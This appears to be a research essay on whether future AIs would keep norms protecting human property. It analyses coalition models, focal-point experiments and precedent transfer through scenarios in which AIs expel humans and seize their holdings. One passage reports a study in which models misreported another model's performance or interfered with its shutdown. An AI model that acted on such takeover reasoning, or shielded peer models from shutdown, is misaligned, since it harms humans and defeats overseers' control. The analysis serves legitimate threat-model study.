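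Critch answered by asking how often Dai intervened. If a supervisor takes over an agent's work at nearly every step, Critch argued, it makes more sense to treat the two as one agent, in which case there is no theft. Critch also denied picking the example because it matters to humans, saying it came from earlier mathematical work on the boundaries that separate agents from their surroundings. Agents need others to respect these boundaries in order to persist.

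Redrawing the boundaries fixes the definition, but the prediction that every civilisation will have thought much about theft still fails. More important for the dispute about humans, an AI whose parts share one set of goals needs no property norm among those parts, whether broad or limited to its own kind. Rival AIs with different goals would still need one among themselves.

### Recognising a norm and following it

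Critch distinguishes between recognising, endorsing and adhering to a norm. Critch has known communities where "premarital sex is bad" was plainly the answer to give on a survey that rewarded matching everyone else, yet most people there had premarital sex. A civilisation that robs its neighbours could likewise recognise that "bad" is the expected answer about robbery and keep robbing them.

A protection norm depends on what agents expect one another to do. Suppose 95 per cent of AIs recognise that robbing humans is bad, but only 30 per cent would defend a human who was robbed. In the simple game with a threshold of one half, an AI that knew both figures would not defend the human. Knowing that most AIs recognise robbery as bad could still help if they had no other evidence about one another's conduct, because they could base their first expectations on an answer that everyone knows.

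Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, asked why anyone should act on these answers. He suspected that the same population, if asked whether to follow its own sense of morality or the common answer, would say its own. Critch replied that the common answer is one consideration among many, and that groups which give it some weight are less likely to have needlessly destructive conflicts.

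Predicting the common answer is also hard for humans. In Critch's example, 10 per cent of a population answers "good" for a simple reason, 20 per cent answers "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 per cent answers "good" for a reason that is difficult to understand. Someone who could follow only the simple reasons would guess "bad", although 80 per cent say "good". Humans might make the same mistake if AIs found a boundary salient for reasons that humans had not thought of.

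Salience also depends on who is taking part. One of Critch's readers, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, thought first of meeting in the square in front of Notre-Dame, not at the Eiffel Tower. The reader then asked Google's Gemini model the same question, and it suggested the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. This was one person's informal trial, but it is a reason not to assume that one model has a single set of focal points, let alone that all models share it.

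### When a boundary pays some more than others

Laboratory tests of Schelling's idea began with games in which everyone gained equally from every solution. In *The Nature of Salience* and *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) had people choose among options that differed only in how the experimenters labelled them. People find focal points easily when their interests don't conflict. Other researchers have widely replicated and extended the 1994 results, according to *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020).

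Different boundaries of protection favor different agents. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when payoffs differ slightly. In one of their games, two anonymous students each chose X or Y, and both won money only if their choices matched. In one version, each got $5 for matching on either label. In the others, one player got $5 and the other got slightly more if they matched on X, and matching on Y reversed these payoffs. X is the more salient label, if only because it comes first. The published instructions told players that matching was in both their interests.

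| Prizes when the players match | Share choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

With equal prizes, the chance of a match is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64 per cent. Players who tossed coins would match half the time, so a difference of ten cents left people worse off than guessing at random. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the players whom X put at a disadvantage chose it, but only about a quarter of those it favoured, so most people chose the option that was better for the other player. When the difference was a dollar or more, most people in both roles chose the option that was better for themselves, which also produces mismatches. Players did no better when other researchers tripled the stakes.

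Focal points mattered more in later experiments, where the game looked more like a dispute over property. In a design described by Isoni and colleagues, two players see valuable discs on a grid, with each player's base marked. Each secretly claims one or more discs, and both get nothing if they claim the same one. The obvious rule is to claim the disc nearer one's own base. The next table shows how much of the available money players could expect to win with and without nearness as a cue.

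| Values of the two discs | Each disc nearer one player | Neither disc clearly nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Here a small difference in value weakened the focal point, and a large one nearly eliminated it. Isoni and colleagues also report an experiment that separated inequality from conflict of interest. In the "pizza night" game, both solutions give the same player more, so the players have no reason to disagree about which to choose. People agreed more often in this game, even when one player got 17 and the other 4, than when each player favoured a different solution. Similarly, weak AIs might accept a boundary that left them much poorer than strong AIs if every likely alternative did the same.

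### What unequal payoffs imply for AIs

Suppose a strong AI and a weak AI each choose whether to defend everybody or only AIs. The strong AI does slightly better if both defend only AIs, because it would take most of what humans own. The weak AI does slightly better if both defend everybody, because otherwise it might be the next to lose protection. The payoffs are invented, and the strong AI's is listed first.

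| | Weak AI defends everybody | Weak AI defends AIs only |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI defends everybody | 5, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Strong AI defends AIs only | 0, 0 | 6, 5 |

This is the $5 and $6 game, in which people matched less than half the time. If AIs behaved similarly, neither boundary would be secure merely because it was simple. But in the laboratory a mismatch leaves both players with nothing, while AIs that failed to agree on a new boundary might carry on under existing law. That would favour humans as long as the law still protected them, but if the AIs had already adopted a kind-only norm, it would favour that norm instead.

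The conflict disappears if every AI expects to gain from robbing humans. Isoni and colleagues report that people usually coordinate on an option that is better for every player, and humans would not be players if the AIs didn't need their consent. So the finding about ten cents counts mainly against boundaries that divide the AIs, such as a minimum level of skill. It counts against expelling humans only if enough AIs worry about their own future.

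Indifferent AIs would make the outcome less certain. In one experiment in the review, two players could match on payoffs of 7 and 6 or on 6 and 6, so one player preferred the first option and the other was indifferent. Only 60 per cent of players in each role chose the first option, which gives a pair a 52 per cent chance of matching. Weak AIs that neither gained nor lost from expelling humans might be similarly hard to predict.

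Labels attached to players seem to resolve conflicts better than labels attached to options. In an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues that the review describes, pairs reached one particular player's preferred solution in 19 per cent of games. When that player moved first, without the other seeing the move, the figure rose to 62 per cent, apparently because both players took going first as a sign of who should get the larger prize. When that player could send a non-binding message, it was 96 per cent.

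"AI" and "human" are also labels for players, and everyone could use them to work out who should give way. In a study by Håkan Holm, Swedish students of both sexes demanded more when they knew that their opponent was a woman. This helped men and women coordinate with each other but led to clashes when two women played together. A rule that AIs prevail over humans would likewise settle disputes between an AI and a human but not between two AIs. AIs would need another rule for disputes among themselves, and that rule might divide them.

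AIs could also talk before choosing, which most of these players could not. In another version of the game with discs, players had 90 seconds to watch and answer each other's claims. They seldom left money unclaimed, and then tried to make their shares as equal as they could. The layout of the discs mostly affected who got the larger share when the shares remained unequal. In one uneven game, according to the American Economic Association, the player favoured by the layout earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches. In many other games, both players claimed the best disc until just before time ran out, each waiting for the other to give way.

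If AIs bargained like this, the simplicity of "AIs only" would matter less than what each AI stood to gain. They might see human property as like unclaimed discs, and a wish for equal shares would cover only the AIs that were bargaining. Weak AIs that wanted the norm to keep protecting humans would have to say so before the deadline and be willing to risk ending without an agreement.

### Whether present models favour other AIs

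All the players in these experiments were human, but there is some evidence about AIs. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between items such as consumer products and academic papers, based on descriptions written by either people or language models. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. This could put people at a disadvantage if AIs did much of the world's hiring and buying.

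But the models may have liked the style of AI-written text without feeling any loyalty to AIs. A model with that preference would also favour a human who used an AI to write, and might turn down an AI that wrote like a person. A boundary based on style would differ from one between AIs and humans, and humans could easily cross it.

Tests of whether models protect one another are more relevant. In 2026, researchers at the University of California reported that some leading models, while assessing or managing another model that faced shutdown, misreported its performance or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. This looks more like taking sides than preferring a style of writing does. But a model might do the same for a human colleague who was about to be fired, or for anything else it thought worth keeping. Its behaviour would then fit a broad norm as well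 as it fits one that protects only AIs.

Models could strongly prefer AIs without expecting other models to do the same. A more direct test of their expectations would reward each model for correctly guessing which victims of a theft other models would defend, with both strong and weak humans and AIs among the victims. If the guesses depended on whether the victim was an AI or a human, "AIs only" would be the focal boundary for those models. If they depended on the victim's strength instead, a weak AI would have good reason to worry about what happened to humans.

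## When a coalition that expels one member goes on to expel others

A weak AI that fears being expelled after the humans can refuse to help expel them. Its refusal matters only if the other AIs need its power to win, and its fear is justified only if they would no longer need it once the humans were gone. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem without any role for precedent. Players learn nothing from watching an expulsion, and a player fears being next only because it can work out who would have a majority afterwards.

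### The rules

Each player has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining players' total power can expel everyone else, and expelled players get nothing and never return. The survivors may then expel some of their own in the same way, until no group can gain by expelling anyone else. The players who are left divide everything in proportion to their power. Two allies may promise never to expel each other, but nobody can enforce the promise, so the other players ignore it.

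A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it has more than half of the coalition's power and is also self-enforcing. We apply this definition to the smallest groups first. A single player is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to expel. A pair is self-enforcing only if the two are equally powerful, because otherwise the stronger one has more than half the power and is self-enforcing alone. Once we know which pairs are self-enforcing, we can work out which groups of three are, then which groups of four.

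The main result predicts who will be left. If the whole society is self-enforcing, nobody is expelled. If it isn't, the group that rules is the one with the least total power among all the groups inside it that have a majority and are self-enforcing. Each member gets a bigger share there than in any other group that could last, and together the members have enough power to form it. There is only one such group as long as no two groups have equal power. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also let players propose coalitions and vote on them, and found that players who look ahead reach the same outcome.

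### Four cases

In the cases below, humans act as a single player. Each AI is named after its power, so AI 5 has a power of 5. The numbers are invented.

| Players | Who is left | Expelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI 3, AI 4, AI 5 | All three | Nobody |
| Humans (2), AI 4, AI 5 | All three | Nobody |
| Humans (0.4), AI 3, AI 4, AI 5 | AI 3, AI 4, AI 5 | Humans |
| Humans (0.4), AI 3, AI 4, AI 5, AI 6.5 | AI 3, AI 4, AI 5 | Humans and AI 6.5 |

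If three AIs hold 3, 4 and 5 units of power, any two have a majority of the 12 units. AI 4 and AI 5 could expel AI 3, which would raise AI 4's share from 33 to 44 per cent. But AI 5 would then have 5 of the remaining 9 units and would expel AI 4. In every possible pair, the stronger member would go on to expel the weaker one, so the weaker member always refuses and all three stay.

Humans with a power of 2 are safe for the same reason. AI 5 can't expel them alone, because it has less than half of the 11 units. AI 4 won't help, because once humans were gone, AI 5 would have a majority and could expel AI 4 too. Here, AI 4's fear of being next is enough to protect humans completely, even if it neither likes them nor needs their labour.

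When humans have only 0.4 and there are three AIs, that protection disappears. The three AIs are self-enforcing without the humans, as the first case shows, so they can expel the humans and stop there. Even AI 3, the weakest of the AIs, is not at risk of being expelled next. Humans can't find a safer alliance either. If they joined any two of the AIs, the stronger AI would outweigh the humans and the weaker AI together (4 against 3.4, 5 against 3.4, or 5 against 4.4).

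Adding AI 6.5 brings the total to 18.9, so a majority needs more than 9.45. AI 3, AI 4 and AI 5 have 12 between them and are self-enforcing. Other trios could also last, such as AI 3, AI 4 and AI 6.5, but AI 3 would get 22 per cent in that trio, compared with 25 per cent alongside AI 4 and AI 5. The strongest AI, AI 6.5, is therefore expelled along with the humans. A norm protecting all AIs would not survive in this case, even if "all AIs" seems the natural place to stop.

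But the other three would have expelled AI 6.5 even if humans had never existed, so the precedent did not cause its expulsion. Of the four cases, only the second supports the claim that AIs endanger themselves by expelling humans, because it is the only one in which removing the humans exposes a previously safe AI to expulsion.

### How strong humans would have to be

Suppose that in the third case humans gradually became stronger. With a power of 0.9, they would still be expelled. With a power of 1.1, they could form a lasting coalition with AI 3 and AI 4, because AI 4 would no longer outweigh the other two members. That coalition has a total power of 8.1, so AI 3 and AI 4 would both get larger shares in it than alongside AI 5, and they would keep the humans and expel AI 5. Being fairly weak helps the humans because a weak partner takes less of the proceeds.

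How much power humans need depends on how evenly matched the AIs are. If two AIs have power 4.8 and 5, humans with 0.4 would be safe because they would tip the balance. If the AIs instead have 4 and 5, the stronger AI would outweigh the weaker AI and the humans combined, and would expel both. The weaker AI would therefore have good reason to stop human power from falling below 1.

The outcome also depends on whether humans stick together. If the humans in the second case split into two blocs with powers of 1.2 and 0.8, the larger bloc is strong enough to keep AI 5 in check, so it can join the two AIs in expelling the smaller bloc.

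The outcome is therefore sensitive to small changes in power, but real AIs would have only rough estimates of one another's strength. An AI that did not know whether humans had a power of 0.9 or 1.1 could not tell whether expelling them was safe. A cautious AI might then leave humans alone, but an AI whose own coalition might be unstable could decide to strike early.

### A hundred equal AIs

If each member has one vote and an expulsion needs more than half the votes, only certain sizes are stable. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, work out these sizes for a club of oligarchs. Two members are stable because neither can outvote the other. Three are not, since any two can expel the third and then be safe. Four are stable because an expulsion takes three votes, and one of those three voters would be expelled next. Clubs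 of five, six or seven can all shrink to four, so the next stable size is eight, then 16, 32, 64 and 128. If the members differ slightly in power, each stable size is one lower (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on), because the stronger member of a pair can expel the weaker.

The hundred equal AIs in the earlier example are therefore unstable with or without humans. Sixty-four of them could expel the other 36 and then stop. But the arithmetic does not determine which 36, so the plotters would need another criterion, such as age or manufacturer, and each AI would favour one that let it stay. The distinction between humans and AIs would not help them choose among AIs. A group could be unstable in theory and still last for a long time because nobody could organise the expulsion.

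If there are 64 AIs and humans have one vote between them, one of the 65 members has to go, and again the model does not determine which. Humans would be the obvious choice, because they are the only member unlike all the others. With 63 AIs, however, humans would be the sixty-fourth member, and expelling them would leave a club that could shrink to 32, so most AIs would be foolish to let them go. I don't expect real AIs to count votes so exactly, but the example shows that whether a further expulsion would benefit its organisers is a separate question from whether they could agree on a victim. Arguments about unravelling tend to conflate the two.

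### Changes that a majority wants but avoids

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended this reasoning to any decision that also changes who makes the next one. A majority may reject a change it wants because the change would give power to people who would go further.

Egorov and Sonin illustrate the idea with a king who is thinking of sharing power. As absolute ruler he gets 5 a year. If he shared power with the middle class, they would feel secure enough to invest, and higher tax revenue would bring him 7. Under full democracy he would get only 1. The middle class likes full democracy best, and once it shared power it would have the authority to introduce it. So the king is choosing between 5 every year and one year of 7 followed by 1 forever. He shares power only if he values next year's income less than a third as much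 as this year's. Otherwise he keeps absolute power, even though both sides would gain if power-sharing could last.

AIs of middling strength could be in the king's position. Say they get 5 while everyone is protected, 7 once the AIs have robbed the humans, and 1 if only the strongest AIs are protected. If humans have enough votes or weapons to help hold the strongest AIs back, removing the humans puts the strongest AIs in charge of the next decision. The middling AIs would then keep protecting the humans and settle for 5, unless they were very impatient. But if humans have no influence, removing them doesn't change who decides next, so the middling AIs can rob them and then block any further change.

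The same fear can work against humans. AIs that had already excluded humans might see some benefit in letting them own property again, but refuse because human owners would go on to ask for votes. People considering Assadi's proposal today may have a fear like the king's, because AIs with property might make everyone richer but would also have more means of pressing for the next concession.

### A ruler who robs one group with another's support

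So far a majority has done the expelling, but a ruler without a majority can often do it with the support of just one group. Weingast's (1997) *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ.

Here is a small version with invented payoffs. Farmers and merchants each have 10. The ruler takes 4 from the farmers and gives 1 of it to the merchants as a bribe. Resisting costs a group 1 and works only if both groups resist. If it works, the farmers get their 4 back and the merchants lose the bribe. The farmers' payoff comes first in each cell.

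| | Merchants resist | Merchants stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | 9, 9 | 5, 11 |
| Farmers give in | 6, 10 | 6, 11 |

The merchants do better by staying out of any resistance, whatever the farmers do, so the farmers give in. No one gains by changing course alone, and the ruler can repeat the exploitation every year. Exploiting one group with another's backing is therefore a stable equilibrium, which lends some support to the view that a norm protecting only one kind would last.

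The merchants might think differently if they could be robbed next. They lose 2 by helping the farmers and would lose 4 if they were robbed in the same way. They should therefore help if doing so would lower their chance of one such robbery by more than 50 percentage points. This makes another equilibrium possible when the two groups face this ruler year after year, in which each defends the other. The ruler expects both to resist and leaves both alone, so neither has to resist.

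To reach that equilibrium, farmers and merchants must agree on what counts as an abuse, but they may honestly disagree about whether a new tax on grain is one. A constitution can help by stating limits in advance, so that both groups recognise the same violations and each expects the other to react to them.

Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to drive the Whigs out of local government and Parliament, and the Tories went along with it. James II then used similar methods against the Tories, who found that they needed the Whigs they had helped to weaken. Leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and the Declaration of Rights in 1689 listed things that a monarch must not do. This is close to what Assadi expects of AIs that rob humans. A large difference is that the Whigs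 were still strong enough to be useful allies.

Writing down limits does not by itself make people defend them. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) points to two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries and former communist ones.

### When one group's resistance adds nothing

Humans correspond to the farmers, ordinary AIs to the merchants and a very strong AI to the ruler. If ordinary AIs can stop the strong AI only with human help, they have the same reason to defend humans as the merchants have to defend the farmers. If they can stop it by themselves, defending humans would use their resources without making them any safer. If the strong AI could beat humans and ordinary AIs together, neither would gain by resisting. Mutual defence therefore protects humans only while their help determines whether the strong AI can be stopped, as it does when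 they have a power of 2 in the coalition model.

Ordinary AIs could instead agree on a constitution that protected only AIs. Egorov and Sonin describe two models of dictatorship that show how this might work. In one, members of a ruling party find out when the leader robs another member, but nobody finds out when he robs an outsider, so members can protect only one another. In the other, a leader accepts limits on his power because his lieutenants would otherwise not trust him to reward them. He has to satisfy only the lieutenants whose support he needs. Humans could make the first arrangement harder by publishing reliable records of what they own and who takes it, though AIs that heard about a theft would still need a reason to care. They might have one if they already treated any seizure without consent as the signal to resist, because ignoring a seizure from humans would make that signal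 less clear.

The people or AIs who would have to carry out the seizure might also protect the victims by refusing. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2021) starts from the fact that rulers rely on administrators. Legal limits can hold, even if the victims can't fight, when administrators think they might be punished for violating rights after the ruler loses power. Their willingness to carry out an illegal order also depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. An AI that wanted to seize human property might need other AIs to alter land registers, move money and run the courts, and these could refuse for fear of being punished later. This protection would fail if the ruler could staff every office with loyal copies of itself.

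Human strength might also give AIs a reason to remove humans. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises Weingast's later work, some of it with Sonia Mittal, on what makes constitutions last. Citizens who feel that a government threatens their assets and well-being will often support action outside the constitution to stop it. Humans who are strong enough to be useful allies may also be strong enough to overturn an arrangement that frightens them. They would be less likely to do so if the constitution left them little to fear from whichever AIs held power.

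### What the models leave out

Assuming that each AI's power stays fixed makes it too easy for expulsions to stop, which favours the view that a norm protecting AIs but not humans would last. AI 3, AI 4 and AI 5 are safe together only while AI 5 is weaker than the other two combined. If AI 5 grew by 20 per cent a year and the others by 10 per cent, it would be stronger than the two combined in the fourth year and could expel both.

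Egorov and Sonin use the struggle after Stalin's death to show how a change in power can upset a stable group. They give Stalin a power of 20 and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, 10, and they divide powers of 3, 4 and 5 among Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin. The group of five is self-enforcing, but once Stalin is dead, the three weakest together outweigh Beria and remove him. Egorov and Sonin chose these numbers to fit the story, as an illustration. The model implies that the remaining three were safe from one another, but Khrushchev's power did not stay fixed, and by the end of 1958 he had pushed out both of the others.

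The ban on binding promises makes humans safer in this model. In the second case, AI 4 protects humans only because it cannot trust AI 5. If the two AIs could inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, or build an enforcer that both trusted, they could expel the humans and keep a promise to divide everything 4 to 5. Both AIs would gain. Humans with a power of 2 would then be no safer than humans with a power of 0.4.

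In the coalition model, expelling others also doesn't damage a player's reputation. Egorov and Sonin discuss a different model, in which rulers fight challengers and the winner decides whether to execute the loser. A loser who is spared can come back and win. Sparing someone who executed a previous rival is dangerous because he may do it again, so rulers who execute rivals are more likely to be executed themselves. A second execution also damages a ruler's reputation less than the first, which makes it more tempting. The model also has a peaceful equilibrium in which winners spare losers and the two take turns in power.

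Adding reputation to the model would strengthen the case that excluding others endangers the excluders, if AIs count humans among the victims. They might not, because every victim in the model is a former or would-be ruler, much like the person deciding whether to spare the killer.

The coalition model also assumes that expulsion does not reduce output, because those expelled destroy nothing, such as data centres, and the survivors work as hard as before. In the third case, expelling humans makes each AI only 3.3 per cent richer, so a fall in output of a little over 3 per cent would cancel the gain. A small fall could also cancel it when humans owned 1 per cent of wealth. In the fourth case, expelling both the humans and AI 6.5 makes each survivor 57.5 per cent richer, so output would have to fall by more than 36 per cent to cancel the gain. Fear of damaging the economy would therefore protect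 poor humans better than it would protect a rich AI.

That conclusion depends on another simplification. The model ties what players own to their strength, whereas real humans could lose nearly all their power while still owning a great deal.

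## What experiments show about precedents carrying over to new cases

The coalition model leaves out what AIs might learn from watching an expulsion. Economists have studied how lessons carry over between cases in simpler settings, mostly with students. They have a group play one game until it settles into a pattern, then switch the group to a similar game and see whether the pattern survives. Nobody in these experiments robs or expels a class of players, so the results apply to AIs only by analogy.

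### New numbers for the same choices

Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, began with a game that rewards trust. Two students each picked a number from 1 to 7. The larger the lower number was, the more both earned, but a student who picked the higher number lost 10 cents for each step between the two. Nearly all pairs settled on 7 within five periods.

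The same pairs then played a prisoner's dilemma, again choosing numbers from 1 to 7. If both picked 7, each got $2.10, and if both picked 1, each got $1.50. A student who picked 1 against a 7 got $2.70 and left the other with 90 cents. In the first period, 71 per cent picked 7. Among other pairs, who played two rounds of the dilemma without the trust game, only 15 per cent picked 7 at the start of one round and 30 per cent at the start of the other. Students who had played the trust game also expected more cooperation from their partners, so they weren't just repeating a number out of habit.

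Camerer and Knez then changed the numbering. Some pairs who had played the trust game went on to a dilemma that kept three of the seven choices, with the same payoffs, but numbered them 1, 2 and 3. Half of these students began with the most cooperative choice, compared with 29 and 42 per cent in the two rounds played by pairs who had not played the trust game. That difference was not statistically significant. With only about two dozen students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but most of the large effect seen with the original numbering had disappeared.

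This result supports the view that a norm protecting only AIs would last. If new numbers can stop most of a precedent from carrying over, the difference between a human and an AI might stop it too. But the numbers labelled choices, not victims, and the experiment tested whether trust carried over. An AI might still be quick to extend suspicion from one case to another, even if it is slow to extend trust.

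In a second experiment, Camerer and Knez added a newcomer to each of four pairs that had learned to pick 7. Each newcomer saw the pair's history, and the pair knew this. All four trios picked 7 in every period of the trust game, while only one of seven trios that started from scratch ended up at 7. This suggests that a precedent can extend to a new member when everyone knows that the member has seen the group's history. New AIs might join an established norm in the same way, whichever owners it protected.

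### When the payoffs change

In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) kept the labels and changed one payoff, *T*. They divided 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh into fourteen groups of ten and paired them anonymously at random in each round. Each student picked X or Y. Two who picked X got 20 each, and two who picked Y got 10 each. If they picked differently, the one who picked X got nothing and the one who picked Y got *T*.

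When *T* is 10 or 15, this is the stag hunt that Lewis discussed, and X is the best choice for a player who is confident enough that the other will pick it too. When *T* is 25 or 30, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and Y earns more in any single round. Cooperation could still be an equilibrium in the dilemma, because the game had only a one-in-six chance of ending after each round, decided by a die roll, and players could punish Y by switching to Y themselves. So a group used to picking X could, in theory, have kept picking it.

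Each group played about thirty rounds with one value of *T*, about thirty with another, and then returned to the original value. The screen displayed the payoffs in red for the stag hunt and black for the dilemma, so the change was easy to see. The table gives the share of choices that were X.

| Values of *T* in the three stages | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
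| 10, 30, 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 25, 15, 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| 15, 25, 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Past play made very little difference. When *T* fell from 30 to 10, the share of people picking X jumped from below 10 per cent to 90 per cent in a single round, even though they had just spent about half an hour betraying one another. Likewise, no group that had cooperated in the stag hunt went on cooperating in the dilemma.

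Bad habits did carry over in two of the fourteen groups, both of which played with *T* at 15 and 25. The confidence formula from the beginning may explain why. X is the better bet in the stag hunt if the chance that the other player picks it is above 10 / (30 − *T*), which is one half when *T* is 10 and two-thirds when *T* is 15. One of the two groups came out of the dilemma expecting only 37 per cent of the others to pick X, well short of two-thirds, and stayed stuck on Y. Precedent seems to matter most when the payoffs leave people in real doubt, though two groups are little evidence.

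If AIs behaved like these students, they would treat an obsolete AI according to what they would gain by robbing it. They might rob one that had savings and nothing to offer even if no one had robbed humans before, and they might leave alone one that was still useful even after robbing humans. This would be bad for obsolete AIs, and also for humans, because sparing humans would do very little to protect an ageing AI. The fear of setting a precedent would restrain AIs only when they were already close to abandoning cooperation with one another.

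Duffy and Fehr also review results in which experience plays a larger role. In a 2000 experiment by Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio, people played a long series of stag hunts in which both the payoffs and the labels kept changing. They couldn't rely on any particular label, and they most often followed the principle of picking whatever was best for everybody. So people can carry a principle across cases that look different, at least if they see many of them and everyone gains from the principle. A single exclusion gives AIs much less to generalise from than a series in which humans, then hybrids, then old AIs lost their property.

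In a 2015 study by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand, some players got used to cooperating in a repeated dilemma and others got used to defecting. Those used to cooperating were later more generous and trusting in several quite different games, each played once with strangers. People who fear unravelling would predict this result. It is hard to reconcile with the sudden reversals in Pittsburgh, and I would not rely heavily on either result holding for AIs.

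### Good precedents and bad ones

A norm that collapses after one bad experience is more dangerous to the excluders than one that recovers. In *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games*, Devetag (2001) compared collapse with recovery among 161 students at the University of Trento, in groups of seven.

One game was a seven-player version of Camerer and Knez's trust game, in which a single low number lowers everyone's payoff. Groups this large nearly always end at 1. In the other, more forgiving game, a number pays only if at least that many people pick it, so a 3 needs three people and a 7 needs all seven. Twelve groups played fourteen rounds of the forgiving game before moving to the trust game. Seven of them learned to pick 7, and six of those did so again in the trust game. None of the eleven groups that played the trust game without this preparation learned to pick 7, and ten of them ended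 with the worst possible result.

Those eleven groups then moved to a forgiving game. Five played its basic version, and in four of these everyone was picking 7 within five rounds, even though the groups had just seen cooperation break down. The other six played a version with a bonus for each extra person who picked the same number, and only one recovered. Devetag suspects that the basic version helped because players were used to earning at least seven points a round, and only a unanimous 7 would now earn them as much. People who dislike losses would take risks to get back to that level.

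AIs that had grown rich by trading with one another might likewise work hard to restore trust after a shock. But an AI that loses everything may not survive until trust recovers, unlike a student who loses one round and plays again in the next.

A 1998 experiment by Marc Knez, which Devetag summarises, is closer to the dispute about humans. Pairs of players learned to share equally, and then a third player joined. Experience of equal sharing made people more likely to act in ways that supported equal shares for all three, but also in ways that supported an alternative built on a coalition. A long record of AIs dealing fairly with one another might also fit two rules, "share with everyone here" and "stick with your partner".

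### What one generation passes to the next

A dominant AI that hopes its successors will imitate it needs them to learn from its example. *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000) compared learning from example with learning from advice. Two students played a game once, then two new students replaced them, and this continued for 81 generations. If both players picked option 1, one got 150 and the other got 50. If both picked option 2, the amounts were reversed. If they picked different options, neither got anything. Each student left private advice for a successor in the same role and received half of what that successor earned.

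From generation 52, Schotter and Sopher also ran two branches. In one, players received advice but could see only the previous generation's choices. In the other, they could see the whole history but received no advice.

| What players had | Generations | Share that coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and the full history | 81 | 58% |
| Advice and the last generation's choices | 80 | 49% |
| The full history only | 66 | 29% |

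Two players who ignored the past and chose at random, using the equilibrium probabilities from game theory, would coordinate 37.5 per cent of the time. Players who saw the full record of past play but received no advice coordinated less often than that. When advice conflicted with the best reply to a player's own stated beliefs, the player still followed the advice about half the time (32 of 62 cases), even though the advisers had hardly any information that the players lacked.

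This result weakens the case for sparing humans to set an example. If successors learn mainly from what they are told, a dominant AI could rob humans, tell its successor to protect old AIs, and hope to be believed. But the students had good reason to trust their advisers, who profited when the students did well. A successor deciding whether to destroy its predecessor would know that the predecessor's advice was self-serving.

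Conventions in the main branch were also unstable. Option 2 prevailed for about 25 generations, including nine in a row, and then almost vanished for 42 before it returned. This happened because some students ignored advice or recommended a change, not because of any outside shock. A norm that protects only AIs might drift in the same way, even if no one drew a lesson from the treatment of humans, and so might a norm that protects both AIs and humans.

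### Supporting those who supported others

In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (1998), Offerman, Potters and Verbon tested Hammond's game of support for the old almost directly. They recruited 77 students at Tilburg University and placed them in lines. Each student who had a turn saw all earlier choices, then chose once whether to support the person before them. A student earned 50 guilders for both giving and receiving support, 15 for only giving, 70 for only receiving, and 30 for neither. After each choice there was a 90 per cent chance that another person would follow.

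In theory, there is an equilibrium in which everyone supports the old, but only 5 of 31 choices were supportive. The students also wrote out complete strategies, and just 2 of 39 made their support depend on what earlier players had done in the way the theory requires. Most planned to give nothing in any circumstances.

Offerman and colleagues then gave new groups a recommendation from an earlier participant: support your predecessor if everyone so far has done so, and otherwise don't. The share of supportive choices rose to 11 of 30. Participants gave support 60 per cent of the time when their predecessor had done so, and 29 per cent of the time when their predecessor had refused. The gap of 31 percentage points is a rough counterpart to *q* in the model of successive AIs, the chance that a successor would judge an AI by its conduct. A *q* of 0.31 falls between the model's two thresholds,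 so it would be high enough for an AI that put a high value on its later survival but too low for one that did not. It was too low for support to pay in the experiment, where supporters earned an average of 36 guilders and refusers 42.5. These figures come from very few choices, all made by students who had just read an explanation of why support pays.

The recommendation could also backfire. Offerman and colleagues simulated the outcome by placing the students' written strategies in random order a million times. With the recommendation, support began at 37 per cent and soon fell to 7 per cent, while without it support stayed near 18 per cent. Strict enforcement caused this unravelling, because about two-fifths of the students still refused to support anyone, and each refusal triggered punishment from everyone who had resolved to punish refusals.

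A gentler rule that did not count punishment as an offence, essentially the "good standing" rule for successive AIs, raised average support to 23 per cent. The rule helped the group, but a student who followed it would have earned slightly less than one who always refused. If a similar share of AIs would never spare a predecessor, a norm of sparing only AIs would be weakened as much as a norm of sparing everyone.

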